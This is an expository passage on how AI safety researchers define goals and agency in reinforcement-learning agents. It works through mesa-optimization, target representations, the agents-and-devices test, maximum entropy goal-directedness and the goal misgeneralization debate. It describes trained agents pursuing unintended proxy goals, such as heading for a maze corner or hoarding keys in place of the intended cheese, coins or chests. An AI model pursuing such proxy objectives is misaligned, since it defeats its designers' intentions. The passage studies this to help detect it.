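The maze network may well be a borderline case of a mesa-optimizer. To count as one, it would have to compare routes or moves by where they lead and choose between them by some stored measure, such as closeness to the top right corner, all within its 15 convolutional layers. The fixed number of layers limits how far ahead it could look.

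A slightly less demanding account requires only the look-ahead. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets out the view that agency is a functional kind with one essential property, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. The R-Max mouse has this ability, but the mouse with the table of move scores does not. The maze network would have it if, while turning right, it also represented what would have followed from turning left.

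### A represented target

Hubinger and colleagues left open whether a system needs search to have a goal, and a natural next step is to define goals without it. On this view, a system has a goal if it has a target representation, an internal state that encodes what or where the target is and steers action accordingly. For example, someone walking back to a car park she believes is to the north-east can have a destination without comparing routes. If a friend persuades her that the car park is to the south, she will turn round.

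This view has the same attraction as Fodor's, that a goal can cause movement, but it doesn't require sentences in the head. The philosopher Fred Dretske worked out how an internal state might come to play this role. Butlin illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because of the correlation. For Dretske, the state then represents red pellets, and the pecking is an action that the bird's "thought" controls.

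Butlin objects that these conditions are too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has activation patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas. It learned to answer "panda" when such a pattern occurs, and it learned this because of the correlation. By Dretske's conditions, AlexNet performs actions, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything.

A defender of target representations can reply that the panda pattern is not one, because it indicates what is in the picture and nothing AlexNet does brings pandas about. A target representation has to make the agent move differently in different circumstances so that it reaches the same target. The bird's state may not meet this requirement either, since "peck when there is something red" could be just a contextual heuristic.

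Mini and colleagues reported a channel that tracks the cheese. This is some evidence that the cheese is a target, but it isn't conclusive, because the channel might only feed a rule for turning towards cheese when it is close. A better test is to edit the channel so that it carries some other location. If the mouse then finds its way to that location through many different mazes, the channel is very probably a target representation. If the edit matters only when the mouse is already near the new location, a heuristic is the better explanation.

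The agent that always found its cheese in the top right corner is a harder case. Its destination never varied, so training may have built a preference for that corner into the weights without producing any activation that represents it. The agent would then resemble a thermostat soldered at 20 degrees, which has no dial showing its target. On this account, the agent that heads for the corner most consistently might have a weaker claim to a goal than the one that sometimes goes for the cheese. A defender can accept this odd result, because a separate representation of the target, like a thermostat's dial, makes it possible to change the target.

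### Adapting to a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world, and does not require any particular internal structure. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets a price to maximize its profit is one, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

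Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. An experimenter then changes the world so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, its behaviour depends on the consequences. It should also switch if the experimenter keeps the cheese's original probabilities but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

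A further intervention separates ends from means. If the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get the cheese equally often wherever it stands, the mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the results of such interventions to label some variables as decisions and others as utilities, the things an agent values for their own sake. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally.

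On this account, the maze network may not count as an agent, because a trained policy no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues accept that a learned policy is, in general, not an agent, though they count the reinforcement learning training that produces it as one. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone modified a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

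The trained mouse's detour around a wall does not show that it adapts, because the wall appears on the screen and the same fixed rule from screens to moves covers the maze with and without it. A proper test needs a change that the screen does not show, such as swapping the effects of "up" and "down". A feedforward policy would go on choosing the same actions, because it has no memory with which to learn from the results. A policy with a memory might notice the change after a few steps and adjust without any change to its weights, which is perhaps why Kenton and colleagues wrote "in general".

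The training could instead be counted as part of the system. Langosco and colleagues came close to performing the required intervention when they moved the coin in some training levels and got a policy that went for the coin more often. But the system then values the coin, or the reward for it. If reaching the end of the level stopped bringing a reward, training would stop favouring it, so reaching the end is only a means. On this account, the frozen policy has no goal and the larger system has the intended one, so neither has the proxy goal that the experiment was supposed to demonstrate.

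Kenton and colleagues point out that their labels depend on which variables the modeller includes, so a different choice of variables can bring the proxy goal back. If the real utility is missing, the algorithm labels the variables that directly affect it as the utility instead. A model that includes the character's moves and final position but leaves out the coin and the reward would therefore have "reaching the end" as its utility. The account was meant to find agents by experiment, but its labels then depend on an observer's choice of variables, although the experimental results do not.

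### The right kind of training

Butlin also thinks training makes the difference, but he reaches the opposite verdict on frozen policies. In his view, an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. That process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs and serves to promote some kind of feedback over whole episodes. Strictly speaking, this is a condition on how the network came about, not on what is inside it, but nobody could establish from behaviour alone that a network meets it.

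The contrast between AlexNet and DQN explains the second condition. AlexNet's answer has no effect on which picture comes next, and the feedback in training specifies the correct label. DQN receives only the change in the game's score, and it has to learn moves that earn nothing now but lead to places where it can earn something later. It learns them by adjusting its estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s, in proportion to the error

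R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Take a mouse that gets 10 points for the cheese, with γ at 0.9. The estimate for the last move rises towards 10. The move before it earns nothing itself, but it leads to a square with a move worth 10, so its estimate rises towards 9, and the one before that towards 8.1. Credit for the cheese gradually spreads back along the route.

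The maze agents learned through PPO, which does not use this formula but also reinforces moves based on later reward. They therefore satisfy Butlin's conditions easily, and still do after training. Butlin counts an output as an action if it has the right kind of cause, and a frozen policy makes its moves because of what it learned.

Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners reproduce, but a heart is not an agent. Learning can similarly produce functions by preserving features that have good effects. A whole system acquires a goal only if the learning uses information about how the system's outputs lead to later inputs and rewards. We can then explain a particular move by what similar moves contribute to reward over an episode.

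Suppose somebody trains a second network, by supervised learning, to copy every move of the maze agent. Butlin would say that the copy is not an agent, even if the two networks behave identically. He also accepts that "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. By the same reasoning, the look-up table from the small mazes would be an agent if reinforcement learning had produced its entries, but not if a programmer had filled in the same ones.

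An engineer who wants to know what a network will do next may find this distinction useless, because the original and the copy will do the same thing. Butlin answers that they do it for different reasons. A move's value for reaching later rewards helped shape the original's policy, but it influenced the copy only through the training data. This answer is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the behaviour arose, but it does not help much with prediction. Butlin also says that his account is not meant to capture what it is for a person to have a goal in mind or for an animal to act from more than habit.

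Butlin's account also bears on which goal the maze agent has. Training preserved the agent's dispositions because they led to reward, which came from the cheese. When the agent heads for the corner and the cheese is elsewhere, the most natural conclusion from this account is that it is failing to achieve its goal of reaching the cheese, much as a heart with an irregular beat fails at its function. Reaching the corner contributed to reward just as regularly, which someone could raise as an objection, but it did so only because the cheese was there.

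In a later paper, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency has several forms. He argues that reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. If he is right, the R-Max mouse and the maze network could both be agents, and the R-Max mouse could be capable of a more demanding kind of agency.

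### Classifying policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to combine the intentional stance with evidence from inside the network. They take from Dennett the idea that a goal-directed system is one that people can describe well as having a goal. They then ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimizing some reward than from chance:

G(π) = P(π | optimized for a random reward) / P(π | picked at random).

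In an environment with ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies that always take the same action in the same state. Picking one at random gives each the same probability. Optimizing for randomly chosen rewards makes some of them more likely, and those policies have a high G. In another version, most states have almost no reward, so a policy has to be far-sighted to do well.

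Calculating G directly is impractical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from optimization, then G is p / (1 − p). A p of 0.8 means the policy is four times as likely to have come from optimization as from chance.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments, solved half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. The classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimized policies did less often. In a simulated taxi environment with 500 states, they then altered 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have made the policies look less goal-directed, but the classifiers' ratings hardly changed, which Xu and Rivera counted as evidence against their classifiers.

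The classifiers in both of these experiments used the policy and features of its behaviour. Only the classifiers in the last experiment, on the language model LLaMA-2-7B, used internal activations. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned some copies of the model with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others with feedback on a single random token, as a rough equivalent of sparse reward. A classifier trained on the activations could distinguish the two groups, and it still could when the models had been fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems.

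This connects the two camps only loosely. G depends only on the policy, so the trained maze network and a look-up table that makes the same moves would have the same score. A classifier that reads activations might distinguish them, but the language-model classifier learned to detect a training method. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it may be detecting quirks of fine-tuning. A similar classifier for maze networks might show whether an agent had learned from sparse rewards, but not whether it was heading for the cheese or the corner.

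## Scoring a goal description against a mechanical one

Xu and Rivera compared policies that came from optimization with policies picked at random. But people who doubt that the coin agent has a goal think it follows a mechanical rule, such as "press right, and jump at obstacles", rather than pressing buttons at random. To find out whether "it wants to go right" is more useful than the rule, an observer has to use both to predict the same moves and count the correct predictions from each.

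Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out a way to do this. An observer has a record of what a system sensed and did. To treat it as a device, the observer looks for a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. To treat it as an agent, the observer guesses what it optimizes, works out the best actions for that and predicts those. Both descriptions are available for any system, and the record contains nothing about its insides. (Langosco and colleagues later used this comparison to define goal misgeneralization.)

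### How the test works

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter can steer the triangle through any sequence of moves, so its path need not come from a program.

Their devices react to the last move and to whatever is directly ahead, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. This makes 24 contexts, and about 280 trillion ways to assign one of the four moves to each. The device mixture averages over every possible table of move probabilities, so the observer doesn't have to choose one assignment. The average can be computed by counting. If a context has come up n times and the triangle moved right in k of them, the mixture predicts "right" with probability (k + 1)/(n + 4). This probability starts at one in four, and the prediction improves as the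 observer sees more moves in that context.

Each imagined agent has one of the four balloons as its goal. For each balloon, a program finds the best move or moves from every square. The agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and a worse one otherwise. Because ε is unknown, Orseau and colleagues average the probability of the triangle's moves over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If there is only one best move at each of T steps, and the triangle always makes it, the average is 1/(T + 1). The agent mixture then averages the results for the four balloons with equal weight.

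Before seeing any moves, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. If the agent mixture gave the actual moves a probability of M_a, and the device mixture gave them M_d, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent | moves) = M_a / (M_a + M_d).

Long sequences have tiny probabilities, so it is easier to compare their negative natural logarithms, which are costs in units called nats. Each extra nat means that a description made the moves about 2.7 times less probable. These are the costs that Orseau and colleagues report:

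| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
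| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The odds are more than 200 million to one that the circling triangle is a device. For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the odds favour an agent by only about 940 to one, because a short direct path is also fairly easy to describe as a set of reactions. The test classifies the 66-step path as an agent's even though it is nearly twice as long as necessary, so it does not require competence.

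Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say of the wall-following triangle that it wants to avoid walls. However, that goal was not among the four. The 45.55 nats are the cost of explaining the path as an attempt to reach a balloon, and an agent mixture that included wall-avoidance would have done better. (The printed figures for this path don't quite agree with each other, since the posterior implies a gap of 17 nats instead of 25, but both favour the device.)

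The verdict on the triangle that changed goals also depends on whether the observer allows an agent to switch. Describing the triangle as an agent with one fixed goal takes 92.14 nats, considerably more than describing it as a device. The figure falls to 30.30 nats if the agent may switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. A goal description of Mini and colleagues' maze network would need some similar allowance, because the network goes to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

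The test compares only two descriptions, so it can favor one even when neither fits well. When the triangle moves at random, guessing each move with probability one quarter gives a total log loss of 138.6 nats, which is lower than that of either description. The test still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device.

### Who pays for the planning

A system can count as an agent on this test without doing any planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without its usual tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, while the goal description, "it wants to win at the game of go", is very short. By the same reasoning, the feedforward maze policy could count as an agent even if it contains no search, and so could the look-up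 table for small mazes.

The goal description is short partly because it leaves out the work of finding good moves. In the gridworld experiments, the observer's program solves the grid for every balloon, but the score doesn't count that computation. A device sees only one cell ahead and doesn't have those solutions. Dennett's compression test also left out the computation needed to find good moves.

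Orseau and colleagues consider a more even-handed version in which a device can be any computer program, with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length. Such a program can contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the planner's length to the description. This limits the goal description's advantage, however long the observer watches. One could also penalize programs for running time, but Orseau and colleagues point out that almost everything may then look like an agent, because the penalty applies to devices' computation but not to agents' planning. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, which is reasonable, though the theory doesn't justify a factor of two in particular.

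### Twenty steps to the right

A small example shows how much the score depends on the prior. Suppose the triangle moves right 20 times along an open corridor and was already moving right at the start, so every step falls in the same context. The device mixture gives the first move a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on up to 20/23. The product is 1/1,771, a log loss of about 7.5 nats.

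Suppose also that one balloon is at the far end and the other three are behind the triangle. The triangle's moves have a probability of 1/21 if its goal is the balloon ahead, and almost zero if its goal is one of the others. The agent mixture gives the balloon ahead a weight of 1/4, so the moves have a total probability of about 1/84, which is a negative log probability of about 4.4 nats. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 95 percent.

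If the observer had considered 400 possible goals and still only one fit, the result would be 1/8,400, or about 9.0 nats. The probability that the triangle is an agent would then be only 17 percent, even though its moves were exactly the same. That probability falls below 50 percent once the observer considers 85 or more goals.

The device's prior is just as open to dispute. Much of its 7.5 nats comes from learning that the triangle is consistent, because the mixture gives real weight to the possibility that the triangle moves up a third of the time. An observer could instead model devices the same way as agents, with one preferred move per context and an unknown error rate. The total would then be 4.4 nats, exactly the same as for the agent with four possible goals.

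Watching for longer doesn't resolve this satisfactorily. With 400 goals and the original device mixture, the verdict goes back to "agent" after 47 steps, but by then the observer has learned only that the triangle keeps going right.

"Move right" is a difficult case for the CoinRun agent because it is about equally short as a goal and as a rule, so small differences in the prior can determine which description scores better. The agent's skill at jumping favors the goal description somewhat. Suppose that five of the twenty steps are jumps over obstacles, that "jump right" is one of the four actions, and that a device's context is whether there is an obstacle ahead. The device description now has two reactions to learn and takes 10.7 nats. An agent description with one fitting goal among 400 still takes 9.0, provided the observer can work out that jumping is best without adding any nats.

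For the mouse that goes to the top right corner, the number of possible goals matters much less. In a maze with 31 open squares, specifying the corner takes ln 31, or about 3.4 nats, and the observer has to do this only once, however many mazes follow. A device whose only input is the next cell would keep making bad predictions at junctions. But a fair comparison requires a device that takes the whole maze as input, as the trained network does. The network predicts its own move probabilities perfectly, but describing it requires writing down 3.5 million weights. A much shorter set of contextual heuristics that predicted the moves nearly as well could beat the goal description, and scoring only the crude devices of the gridworld can't rule that out.

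### Any fixed behaviour has some goal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) raise a more basic problem for the test in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They let an observer attribute to a system both a goal and beliefs about its surroundings, and those beliefs may be quite wrong. They prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some combination of goal and beliefs.

The proof needs only a contrived combination of goal and beliefs. The observer supposes the system believes that it must do exactly what it does and that any other move would make success impossible. Even the circling triangle then counts as a perfectly rational agent. The brick's objective in the discussion of mesa-optimizers is contrived in the same way, although here most of the contrivance is in the beliefs. Policies that choose at random between moves are a technical exception. No combination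 makes such a policy the only optimal one, because the deterministic policies it mixes would do equally well.

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and name *Agents and Devices* as an approach that has to overcome it. The technical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), goes a little further and questions whether we can tell agents from non-agents this way even in principle.

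Orseau and colleagues can answer that they never claimed that no goals fit devices, only that the goals that fit take a long description. The circling triangle's silly goal takes at least as long to describe as its circles, so a prior that favours short goals will give it very little weight. This is a good answer, but it makes the distinction between agents and devices depend almost entirely on the prior. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't determine which attributions are more natural, and they suspect that the answer lies in the limits on an agent's memory and computation.

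*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) treats this dependence as a feature of agency itself, arguing that agency exists only relative to a frame of reference. It suggests that the intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, but it does not define frames mathematically. Orseau and colleagues would presumably not object to calling agency frame-dependent, since the subtitle of their paper describes its definition of agency as relative.

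### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a graded score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A policy scores high for a goal if we can predict its actions well by assuming it is optimizing that goal.

In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, sees cheese on the left or the right with equal probability, and moves one way. The goal is a utility function that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. An observer who assumed a perfect mouse would be infinitely surprised by its first mistake. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible level of success and, for each, take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does.

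For a single decision, these policies give each action a probability proportional to e raised to the power β × (expected utility of the action). The number β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the mouse than random guessing does:

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(action | observation) − ln(1 / number of actions) ) ],

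where π is the actual policy, π_β is the predicted one and the sum runs over all decisions.

Take a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. Setting β to ln 2 gives a predicted probability of exactly 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two actions. (So does a mouse that always avoids it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on such scores.)

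Doubling the utilities does not change the MEG score, because β halves to compensate. A policy scores zero for any goal that it cannot affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so MEG measures an amount of evidence, not a percentage. A mouse that pursues its goal equally consistently in two mazes can score higher in the longer one.

### The mouse that always goes right

If a mouse goes right whatever it sees, MEG can distinguish the hypothesis that it wants cheese from the hypothesis that it wants to be on the right, provided that the cheese sometimes moves. If the cheese is always on the right, both hypotheses predict every move and score 0.69. If the cheese is equally often on the left and the right, the mouse gets it only half the time. The cheese hypothesis then predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance and scores 0, while the hypothesis that it wants to be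 on the right still scores 0.69.

The score for cheese falls only gradually as exceptions are added, and is still 0.60 when the cheese is on the left in 2 percent of cases. Someone who measures MEG in nearly the same conditions as training will therefore find strong evidence for the intended goal in a mouse that ignores the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues recognize this problem, citing goal misgeneralization as an example. They suggest measuring MEG after deliberate changes to the environment, as in the experiments that Kenton and colleagues proposed for identifying agents, but leave this to future work.

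MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about policies whose actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable. If the actions carry no further information about the outcome once that variable is known, the policy scores at least as high for some goal about the variable as for any goal about the outcome. They present this as an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a long-term goal without looking far ahead. But it also makes it harder to tell a proxy goal from the intended one. In the original CoinRun training levels, whether the character gets the coin depends only on whether it reaches the end. Some goal about the character's position must therefore score at least as high as the coin, whatever the network has learned, so scores from these levels can never favour the coin over every goal about position.

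Even with the cheese on both sides, the 0.69 for "right" is less impressive than it looks, because in a world of one move, being on the right is the same as having moved right. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the class of possible goals is rich enough, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. That has happened here, and a spring that pushed the mouse to the right would get the same score.

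MEG compares a goal with random action, not with a reactive rule. In the corridor example, 20 steps to the right earn a MEG of 20 × ln 4, or 27.7 nats, for the balloon at the far end. Most of that score is evidence only that the triangle does something regular, because the simple device mixture, which had no information about balloons, also beat random guessing by 20.2 nats. MEG by itself therefore cannot distinguish a goal from a habit. Orseau and colleagues' test does compare the two, though its result depends on the prior weight given to the habit. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated utility functions as a partial remedy, but this would not help here, because "right" is as simple as a goal can be.

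### What MEG found in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. It gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else, and with probability 0.3 the wind also blows it up one square. They computed one score for the actual reward and another for the best utility function a small neural network could find.

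The first test used policies that acted at random some fraction of the time. At a fraction of 0.1, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the learned utility. At 0.5 the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and at 0.9 both were close to zero. The scores fall with randomness, as they should, but the gap between the actual reward and the learned utility is surprisingly large. This is probably because, under MEG, a goal-directed policy should rarely make serious mistakes, whereas these policies make mistakes just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere.

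In the second experiment, the policies were optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four. This made the task easier, so doing well at it was weaker evidence of optimization. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8 at three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. The score for the learned utility stayed between 32 and 36. (With one square it was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the actual reward. The search for a utility function does not always find the best one, so its result is only a lower bound.)

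The policy for the four-square region always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrow proxy that rewarded only those squares scored almost twice as high as the objective the policy had been optimized for. The policy had not failed at anything. Perfectly good agents can be expected to have a high MEG for a proxy goal, so a high MEG is not by itself a sign of goal misgeneralization.

MEG would also be hard to compute for the real CoinRun or maze networks. The observer has to be able to run other policies in the environment, and the calculation may be intractable when there are many variables. MacDermott and colleagues think that examining a network's internals might eventually identify its goals more robustly, and they hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*,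 also raise philosophical objections, mainly that such scores depend on how the modeller formalizes goals.

### Capability, habits and newer measures

A low score can mean that a system does not pursue a goal or that it is bad at pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how much of its own ability a system uses. If R is its average reward, R₀ that of a policy acting uniformly at random, and R* the most that a system with the same capabilities could get, then

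goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

Everitt and colleagues estimate R* from subtasks. For example, a language model might have to build the tallest possible two-block tower using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. They first test how accurately the model can measure a block when that is its only task, then simulate the towers it would build if it measured that accurately throughout. In early 2025, most of the models they tested scored below 1 even with five or fewer blocks, often because they took too few measurements.

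Like MEG, this measure uses random action as its baseline, so it has the same weakness. The retrained CoinRun agent of Armstrong and colleagues, for example, collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels. Suppose that a network with its skills could collect every coin, and that random button-pressing collected none. The agent's goal-directedness towards the coin would then be 0.59, and it would seem to pursue coins moderately. If the baseline were instead the crude rightward script, which collected the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, the score would be 3.63/44.50, or about 0.08, and the agent would seem to collect coins mostly by running into them.

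*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that includes reactive systems. At its lowest level, a system has no goal representation and its behaviour is "purely reactive". Higher levels depend on how well a system keeps to its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. The lowest level combines two separate properties, since a feedforward policy that reacts to each screen separately may still contain a target representation.

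Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both behaviour and internals. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grids to a goal square, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference to its performance, which counts against a mere habit of moving in some direction. (The maze agent that learned with the cheese fixed in the corner would fail this test badly, because it would go to the top right even in a mirror image with the cheese at the top left.)

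Arghal and colleagues also left a key in some grids where there was no door to open. The model picked it up in 17 percent of its runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. A score against the optimal policy would count these moves as errors, although they look like signs of a second goal or a habit of collecting keys. The team then trained probes, small models that read information from a network's activations, and recovered a coarse map of the positions of the model and its goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The map lets an observer distinguish a model that doesn't pursue the goal from one that is mistaken about where the goal is, which none of the purely behavioural scores can do.

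*EVOKE* (2026), which presents a method for training decision-making agents, makes the most direct comparison between goals and habits. Its test uses 812 pairs of goals from games that the agents had not seen in training. Both goals in a pair come with the same state, history and available actions, but no action advances both. An agent solves a pair only by choosing correctly for both goals. Random choice solves 0.3 percent of pairs, and an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation solves none. An initial policy solved 19.5 percent, and in more than half of its errors it chose the action that was right for the other goal. After the full training, such habitual errors made up 6.4 percent of decisions.

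The always-right mouse fails this kind of test if the experimenter presents the same row twice, with the cheese first on one side and then on the other. The test works for cheese because the cheese is on the screen and the experimenter can move it. It doesn't work for "right" or "the top right corner", because whatever makes these policies pursue those targets is in their weights, and the experimenter can't change it by changing the screen.

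## How goal misgeneralization research defines a goal

Researchers who study goal misgeneralization mostly define goals by behaviour, but disagree about what the behaviour has to show. The CoinRun team used one definition in 2021 and replaced it in 2022, and Shah and colleagues at DeepMind wrote another. The same agent can count as pursuing the wrong goal under one of these definitions and as merely lacking an ability under another.

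### The intentional stance in 2021

The 2021 version of the CoinRun paper defined an agent's behavioural objective as its goal under the intentional stance, without assuming that the network represents this goal. The team chose this informal definition because people already understand one another's intentions this way and a formal definition was beyond the project's scope.

Langosco and colleagues' game Keys and Chests shows how loosely this research defines a goal. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They wrote that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible, "while sometimes visiting chests".

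The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Someone taking the intentional stance could say that it wanted more keys and falsely believed that more were available. But a contextual heuristic such as "move towards anything that looks like a key" would predict the same mistake, and the 2021 definition gives no way to choose between the two descriptions.

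Hubinger and colleagues defined the behavioural objective more formally, as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. The CoinRun team objected that if the method treats every action as correct, the result may be as uninformative as the objective of the brick, and no agent could ever be bad at pursuing its own objective. If the method allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes.

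### The argument over terms

Hubinger and colleagues had coined "inner alignment" for the narrower question of whether the objective used by a learned search matches the training objective. By 2021, some people on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, were also applying the term to any agent that stays competent out of distribution but does the wrong thing. The CoinRun team called their results failures of "objective robustness", partly to avoid implying that they had found a mesa-optimizer. Rohin Shah, lead author on the DeepMind paper, later proposed "goal misgeneralization", and Langosco and colleagues adopted it.

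The difference in vocabulary reflected a disagreement about approach. Researchers can start from the model's objective and ask whether it is the right one, or they can try to predict how the model will behave in new situations and mention objectives only where they help. Shah strongly preferred the second approach, much of which came from his talks. The CoinRun team thought the first could still be useful if networks learn to plan towards goals that they represent, and if researchers can find out how they do this.

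In Hubinger's scheme, a model has "intent alignment" if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective would be good for people. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a forum post, suggested that the definition could refer instead to the mesa-objective, the model's internal objective. A policy that does no search would then have no objective to assess. Some participants in the discussion were unsure whether even humans count as mesa-optimizers.

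jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, made the fullest case for a behavioural definition. (jbkjr is the username of Jack Koch, one of the three lead authors of the CoinRun paper.) What people care about in the end, according to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, is the effect of a system's behaviour on the world. The post therefore makes a system's internal workings secondary to the question of whether it is an agent, while granting that knowledge of them is probably the best guide to what the system will do out of distribution.

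Shah mostly agreed, but objected in the comments that this definition could not support arguments about AI risk. People who make those arguments predict that a system will do something new because it has the wrong goal. Shah asked why the intentional strategy should keep working in circumstances unlike any that people have observed, if having a goal only means being predictable by that strategy.

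jbkjr replied that one could require the intentional description to hold out of distribution as well. Building such a description would take further assumptions about the system's architecture and inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that its training tends to favour. But these assumptions would explain why the description works, and would not replace it as the meaning of "agent". Shah agreed with all of this.

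The two of them differed less about the definition than about how much an observer could conclude from it. "The mouse wants the corner" can be an acceptable description of the test runs even if nobody has examined the network's internals. But to predict what the mouse will do if a wall blocks the corner, an observer needs some reason to think the description will still hold, and the definition doesn't provide one.

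### The 2022 definition and its gridworld check

David Krueger, who joined the CoinRun project after the first preprint, proposed using the agents-and-devices test. In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues used it to give goal misgeneralization a formal definition. Their Definition 2.1 has two conditions:

- the policy's test reward is low;
- on average over its test runs, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

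Here τ is a trajectory, the record of one run, and p_agt and p_dev are its probabilities under the agent mixture and the device mixture. The second condition therefore requires that describing the policy by its possible goals predicts its moves better than describing it by mechanical rules. The behavioural objective also becomes a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single goal. A reward gets more weight if it has a higher prior probability and if it predicts the run well.

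The first condition sometimes depends on what the designers wanted. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. After they excluded cases where the line was in the way, the agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. They call this goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines, so the same network making the same moves would not be a failure if the designers had wanted it to collect yellow things.

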